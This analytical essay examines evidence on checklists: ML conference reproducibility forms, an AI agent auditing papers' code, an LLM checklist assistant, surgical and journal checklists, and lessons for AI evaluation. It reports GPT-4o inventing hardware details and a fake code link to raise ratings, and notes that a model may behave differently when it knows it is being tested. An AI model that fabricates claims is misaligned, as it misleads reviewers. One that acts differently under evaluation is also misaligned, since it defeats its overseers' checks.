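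Their most striking figure is less reliable. In the main part of the conference, authors gave 2,074 explanations for answering "no", and Jinnath and Zhao class 44.9% of them as poor or in bad faith because they were blank or no more than ten words long. By this rule, "too computationally expensive" is a poor explanation for leaving out error bars. But *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper about email agents, reprints the NeurIPS instructions, which give that reason as an example of a proper one. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which authors could easily meet by padding.

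Running the authors' code is a much better check. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) did this for 36 papers that the STAI-X conference had accepted but not yet published. The papers' authors stated which script produced each figure and table, how to run it and what it should output. An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of the 133 results.

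After people had reviewed the agent's findings, the organisers reported 20 problems to the teams behind ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. One team admitted that several scripts it had listed as available were missing, then supplied them and corrected its checklist. All ten teams updated their code, and the organisers closed every case before publication. The checklist helped by giving the agent specific claims to test, but the testing exposed the false ones.

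The audit did not fully check 68 of the 133 results because the organisers lacked the time or computing power, so the ten papers are best read as a minimum.

#### How a checklist can narrow an audit

Dong and colleagues then repeated the audit of those ten papers, three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent asked for clarification or repairs in 58.1% of its assessments with the completed checklists and 71.8% with the blank ones.

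Some of that reduction is useful. If the authors have explained that their data is confidential, asking them to upload it is pointless. But in one case the checklist led the agent to miss an error. The authors had stated that a table was to be assembled from saved results, and in all three runs with the checklist, the agent assembled it that way and looked no further. In one run without the checklist, the agent traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found that its threshold differed from the one in the paper.

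The experiment can't show how many of the dropped requests were justified, because nobody had an independent list of the real faults. The agent was also inconsistent, requesting action on 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results in three runs with the same completed checklists. Still, auditors could easily examine a few results before reading the authors' answers, to guard against being steered by them.

Saved results can also hide fabrication, because a script that reads invented numbers from a file will reproduce the invented table. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that self-reported checklists verify what authors intended rather than what they did, and that someone who made up their results could fill in even a detailed checklist such as REFORMS.

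### The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant

By 2024, the NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions and covered ethics and social impact as well as reproducibility. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and explain each answer. Under the current instructions, the organisers reject, without review, any paper that lacks a checklist. They accept a "no" with a good reason, and NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that such an answer typically isn't grounds for rejection. This reduces the temptation to answer falsely, though "yes" is generally preferable under the instructions.

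Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tested whether a language model could help authors complete the checklist. Authors volunteered 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers because some submitted theirs more than once. For each question, GPT-4 read the paper, the answer and the explanation, then suggested improvements and gave a rating. Only the authors saw the feedback.

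Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something, though their expectations had been even higher. Among 52 responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. The complaints about strictness are understandable. Every submission got "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more, so authors couldn't tell from the ratings which problem to fix first.

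#### What the authors changed

In 35 survey responses, authors described specific changes they planned to make. The most common change, in 14 responses, was to write better explanations in the checklist itself. Authors mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing to the paper in only six responses.

Goldberg and colleagues also compared versions in the 40 cases where an author submitted the same paper twice. The author changed at least one explanation in 39 of these cases and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the rewritten explanations were at least twice as long as before, but the ratings changed much less.

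| What the author changed on a question | Rating improved | Rating got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the answer nor the explanation | 7% | 12% |
| The explanation | 13% | 5% |
| The answer | 15% | 2% |

The trial had no control group, and the participating authors were volunteers working close to a deadline, when people revise their papers anyway. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the changes to the assistant.

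Even if the assistant did cause the longer explanations, they wouldn't prove that the research was better. Suppose an author ran each experiment once and explained the lack of error bars with "too expensive". After the feedback, the author writes a paragraph on the price of computing time. Readers now know more, but each experiment has still been run only once. Another author might write "five runs, see Section 4", which is much shorter and describes a better experiment.

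#### Misleading the assistant

NeurIPS (2024) shows that explanations can drift from the research they describe. A second model, GPT-4o, rewrote the explanations over three rounds using the assistant's feedback, while the paper stayed the same. Average ratings rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases GPT-4o made things up, including a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder link to nonexistent code. The assistant accepted both, although it had the paper to compare them with.

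Authors who want honest advice have no reason to do this, but they would have one if a conference used the assistant to screen papers. NeurIPS concluded that the assistant would be a poor substitute for human review.

*ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar assistant for language-processing conferences. Twelve of the 13 users who tried it found it useful and easy to use, but this doesn't establish whether their answers became more accurate. According to the paper, authors often fill in the checklist at the last moment, when they rarely have time to rerun an experiment.

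### An experiment without a control group

When NeurIPS introduced its broader checklist in 2021, the organisers called it "experimental". In July 2025 the computer scientist Ben Recht pointed out that the experiment had no control group. By then the checklist had grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, and one line about error bars had become a long paragraph. He complained that nobody had shown that these statistical rules made papers any better, and authors still didn't have to release their code.

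The statistician Andrew Gelman partly agreed. In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), he calls the NeurIPS list "ridiculously detailed" and thinks that compulsory checklists should meet a higher standard than optional ones. But he also thinks that checklists can be useful, depending on their contents, and that a bad one is not an argument against statistics. Jessica Hullman, who had argued for reporting uncertainty more thoroughly, objected that dismissing the checklist without offering an alternative implies that there is no problem.

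Recht (2025) argues in *metascience of pull requests* for stronger norms for sharing code, data and models. He thinks systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and that readers can find systematic errors by trying the code themselves.

Recht has a point about systematic errors. The faulty grader in CVE-Bench shifted scores by more than 30 points, and no error bar would have revealed it. Dong and colleagues' agent could find the wrong threshold only because the code was available. But readers often don't try the code, as the NeurIPS reviews showed, and sampling error still matters to anyone choosing between two models whose scores differ by a few points. Recht also credits openness with much of the field's progress, but that progress had many causes, and there is no control group to separate the effect of openness from the others.

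None of the replies answers his main objection. Without a control group, we don't know how much effect, if any, the NeurIPS checklist has. The 2014 experiment with two groups of reviewers shows that the conference can run a controlled comparison. For example, it could send the checklist early to a random half of willing authors and compare the number of errors in the two groups' papers.

### The 2020 CheckList user study

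A small 2020 study of *CheckList* had a comparison group. CheckList is a method for testing language models, not a form to fill in. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the paper that introduced it, arranges tests in a matrix. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes that shouldn't affect the model's answer (such as a typo), and changes that should affect it in a known way.

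The researchers recruited 18 people with at least intermediate experience in language processing, eight from industry and ten from universities. Each had two hours, including instructions, to look for faults in a model that judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Six people got no further guidance, six got a list of abilities with short descriptions, and six got the list plus software for generating many examples from a template. To save time, everyone wrote only the simplest kind of test, so the study covered just one column of the matrix.

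| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounted for most of the improvement. People who had it found an average of 3.3 more bugs than people without guidance, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 5.2 if the paper's reported spreads are standard deviations. The software produced far more examples but added less than one bug per person. People without the list mostly tested a few familiar areas, such as vocabulary and typing errors, and didn't think of the others.

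This comes closer to testing whether people find errors than the conference data does, because the researchers counted the faults people found in the same model in the same amount of time. Most of the conference studies count a "yes" the same whether or not it is true.

The study has weaknesses too. The researchers divided participants equally but don't say they did so at random, and with six to a group, one or two unusually good testers could affect the results. A "bug" was a test on which the participant rated the model's failure at least 3 out of 5 for severity, so two tests that exposed the same weakness counted as two bugs. Participants might also have overrated the failures they found, but a new person who rated the same failures arrived at nearly identical totals. The faults were in a model, and it is not yet known whether a list of ways graders fail would help people as much in finding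 faults in a benchmark.

The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial system that detects positive and negative opinions in text. The team already tested this system extensively, including on negation. Using the matrix, the team came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it hadn't known about. This exercise had no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the tests, so five hours of concentrated work with outside experts might have revealed some of the same bugs without the matrix.

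## Evidence from controlled trials in medicine and science

Hospitals record deaths and infections whether or not staff use a checklist, so researchers can measure what a checklist changes. The best-known checklist is the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, whose 19 items include marking the site of the operation, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. The surgical team confirms the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

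### Three studies of one surgical checklist

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The study covered eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Complications and deaths fell sharply, and thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist.

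In 2010, Ontario, Canada, began publishing how often its hospitals used surgical checklists, so nearly all of them adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, using three months of records from before each hospital adopted a checklist and three months from after.

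*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) describes a Norwegian trial that added random assignment. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals started using the checklist in random order, three to four weeks apart. In this "stepped-wedge" design, every group eventually gets the checklist, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

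| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Eight hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues | Five specialties, random order | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4% |

The complication rates aren't comparable across studies, because the Norwegian researchers also counted minor complications, while the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which can miss some complications. Deaths are harder to miss, and in Ontario the 95% interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. This is compatible with a modest benefit but not with the halving seen in 2009.

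### Testing the rival explanations

When a surgical checklist fails to reduce deaths, an obvious possible explanation is that teams did not fully use it. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death there were 77% lower when teams completed it and 57% higher when they skipped it. Skipping the checklist is unlikely to have caused that increase, so teams were probably skipping it for patients who were already in danger. Comparing completed checklists with skipped ones therefore exaggerates the benefit.

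The Norwegian trial has a milder version of this problem. Its abstract gives the complication rate with the checklist as 11.5%, but that covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts. The rate for all 3,083 operations implies that about 15% of the other 820 had complications, which is still well below the 19.9% before the checklist. Most of the teams in those 820 operations had used part of the checklist, which may have helped, but something else may also have been improving.

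Critics of the trial point to a change in the mix of patients. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, notes that the groups differed in specialty and anaesthetic. Orthopaedics rose from 33% to 55% of operations. This shift matters less than it appears to, because heart and chest surgery, by far the riskiest specialty, made up about 13% in both periods. After adjusting for specialty, urgency, time and other factors, the trial's researchers still found that the checklist roughly halved the odds of a complication, though this analysis again left out the 820 operations. Randomising the order of only five specialties also gives much less protection against bias than randomising thousands of patients.

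The same review describes an Indian trial that randomised 700 patients. Deaths and bleeding fell, but the total complication rate didn't change. The treating teams knew which group each patient was in and may have carried habits from one group to the other.

#### Training and teamwork

The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had a local leader for the project and help from the researchers. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or special intervention.

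The results for individual hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way. At one hospital, timely antibiotics rose from 30% of eligible patients to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which is consistent with the checklist prompting staff to do something they had been neglecting. Across the other hospitals, complications still fell from about 10% to 7%. At one of these, staff were already completing all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and this didn't change, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better briefings could explain that, as could chance or staff taking extra care because they knew they were being studied. Haynes and colleagues found the same overall improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff without an observer still knew about the project.

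A Norwegian study shows a similar gap between changes in the steps and changes in the outcome. In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (2019), Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues reported that infections in three of the specialties fell from 7.4% to 3.6%, while antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%. For antibiotics alone to explain the fall in infections, each extra patient who got them in time would need a 44-percentage-point drop in infection risk (3.8/8.6), which is impossible when the average risk was 7.4%. Most of the improvement must have had other causes. The implementation team had also given advice in operating theatres and put up posters showing how often staff used the checklist.

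More coaching doesn't guarantee better outcomes either. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017) reports a randomised trial of a childbirth checklist in 60 pairs of health facilities. The programme included 43 day-long coaching visits over eight months, according to *Unpacking the null*, a later analysis. Harvard's *Checklist and coaching program in India markedly improved childbirth care* reports that care during labour improved markedly but death rates did not fall. Staff can follow more of the recommended steps without addressing the causes of most deaths.

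#### Trends and low risk

Surgical outcomes tend to improve over time, which would make the checklist look more effective in a before-and-after study. That trend therefore can't easily explain why the Ontario study found so little improvement. Scottish data offer a better check on trends. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, lists a national study in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no such trend among patients who had no surgery. However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the checklist may not account for the whole fall.

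Ontario's patients were also at low risk, but that can't be the main reason deaths fell so little. About 61% were day cases and a fifth had eye surgery, which left few deaths to prevent. But emergency patients had a death rate of 4.51%, three times the starting rate in the 2009 study, and it fell only to 4.12%.

Differences in how hospitals introduced the checklist, together with some exaggeration in the 2009 result, seem a better explanation for the conflicting results. The checklist probably does prevent complications where staff take it seriously and would otherwise often omit useful steps. Ordering every hospital to use it and letting each report its own compliance achieves much less. Success at individual hospitals isn't enough to show that the checklist works. Among 101 hospitals in Ontario, complications fell significantly at six and rose significantly at three, while chance alone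 would produce about five significant changes.

### Checklists for research papers

Scientific journals have run comparable tests, but these measure what a paper discloses. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*. For half, the journal asked authors to complete a checklist from ARRIVE, a guideline for reporting animal experiments, and give the page where each item appeared. Trained assessors, who didn't know which papers were in which group, then read the 672 that the journal accepted.

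No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper satisfied 39.5% of the relevant items with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Only one of the 38 items improved significantly. The share of papers that described how the animals lived, such as their food and lighting, was 74.1% with the checklist and 52.1% without it. An author can add those details in a few minutes after the experiment is over. The checklist also increased the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

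Full compliance was a severe test, because a paper with a 90% chance of satisfying each item independently would satisfy all 38 only about 2% of the time. Twenty-nine of the items were at least slightly more common in the checklist group, so a small general benefit is plausible, but that is little benefit for the work the checklist required of authors.

Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* offers limited evidence of what such a comparison might find. Only three of the papers it examined came with a checklist, and the researchers found inconsistencies between what authors had claimed and what they had published.

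#### The Nature journals

A different checklist seems to have worked better. From May 2013, *Nature* and its sister journals required authors of life-science papers to complete it while revising their manuscripts. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) examined whether papers on animal experiments addressed randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals. The share that addressed every applicable item rose from 0 of 203 papers before the change to 31 of 189 (16.4%) after it. The share stayed below 1% in similar papers from other publishers, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation.

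This study wasn't a randomised trial, and it differs from the ARRIVE trial in too many ways to tell what explains their different results. Its measure covered four items instead of 38, and authors completed the form during revision, when they were close to publication in a prestigious journal and so had a strong reason to cooperate.

Most of the improvement was in disclosure. An experiment is blinded if the people handling the animals or measuring the results don't know which animals received which treatment. The share of papers reporting blinding rose from 4.0% to 22.8%. About another 40% met the requirement by discussing blinding, but didn't report doing it. This disclosure lets readers treat unblinded results with more suspicion, but it doesn't improve the experiment itself.

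Even the rise to 22.8% doesn't show that more researchers blinded their experiments. Most of the animal work was over by the revision stage, so many of these researchers had probably already used blinding and only added a mention of it. Similarly, completing an AI evaluation checklist after the scored run can change what is reported but not how the run was done.

#### Asking someone other than the author

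Editors and reviewers can check papers against reporting guidelines instead of relying on authors to do so. Hair and colleagues cite earlier research in which such checks during peer review significantly improved reporting. Later trials used CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials in medicine. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), an expert assessed how completely manuscripts at *BMJ Open* reported their trials. With only 12 manuscripts in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect.

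*Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* described a plan for a larger trial, with at least 83 published articles per group. Reviewers would get a reminder of the ten most important and poorly reported items, with short explanations. Limiting the list to ten items avoids much of the burden of ARRIVE. The outcome was the share of those items that the published articles reported, so a clear success would have shown that the papers were more complete, but not that the trials they described were better run.

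Another option is to help authors earlier, while they are writing. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, compared templates that had reporting guidance built in with advice only on which guideline to use. The trial found no reliable evidence that the templates made papers more complete.

Tightening a journal's instructions may achieve little without enforcement. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* audited 580 papers in the *Journal of Neurophysiology* after the publisher had updated its instructions. Several practices had stayed the same or worsened, and 60% of papers still wrongly reported the standard error of the mean.

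Medicine also has reporting guidelines for AI, including CONSORT-AI for trials of AI systems and TRIPOD+AI for prediction models. Counting how many items published papers satisfy can show what authors leave out, but not how much the guideline helped. In the ARRIVE trial, 74% of papers in the checklist group described the animals' living conditions, but so did 52% of papers in the control group, where the checklist wasn't requested. Without that comparison, the checklist would have seemed more effective than it was.

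### What carries over to model evaluation

The surgical checklist works best when it prompts an action that people already know is useful. Haynes and colleagues cite research in which correctly timed antibiotics reduced wound infections by 33% to 88%. Evaluators can take some comparable actions, such as running the grader on an agent that does nothing, or checking whether tuning and test questions share IDs. These suit a checklist because a competent person knows what to do and can see whether it has worked.

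Two careful evaluators may reach opposite conclusions about whether 200 exam questions represent what taxpayers ask, yet both can tick the box on a checklist. Items that require this kind of judgement need a written argument that someone who knows the subject can criticise.

A checklist also helps only if people would otherwise skip some of its steps. Before writing one, an evaluation team could review its last 20 evaluations and count how often people omitted each step. If nobody tested the grader in 12 of them, testing the grader belongs near the top of the list.

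In surgery, the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses hear one another's answers to the checklist and can object before the operation starts. Many model evaluations lack this safeguard, because a researcher working alone can answer every item without anyone noticing a mistake. Having a second person read out the list would provide some of the same protection, with much less effort than 43 coaching visits.

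Evaluators of AI models will have to revise their checklists more often than surgeons do, even though frequent changes can cause confusion. In surgery, counting sponges will be as useful next year as it is now, and the patient's body doesn't change in response to the checklist. If AI evaluators block a website that hosts the answers to a test, the answers may still appear on another site or in the next model's training data. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. General items such as "prevent cheating" stay current longer than specific ones but are harder to follow.

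Trials like the surgical ones would also be harder to run on AI evaluations. Suppose 20% of evaluations contain a serious error and a checklist halves that. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 200 evaluations with the checklist and 200 without (7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.10²). Introducing the checklist team by team, as in Norway, would take more evaluations, because those by the same team tend to share mistakes. An organisation that runs 50 evaluations a year would need at least eight years, so several organisations would have to pool their evaluations.
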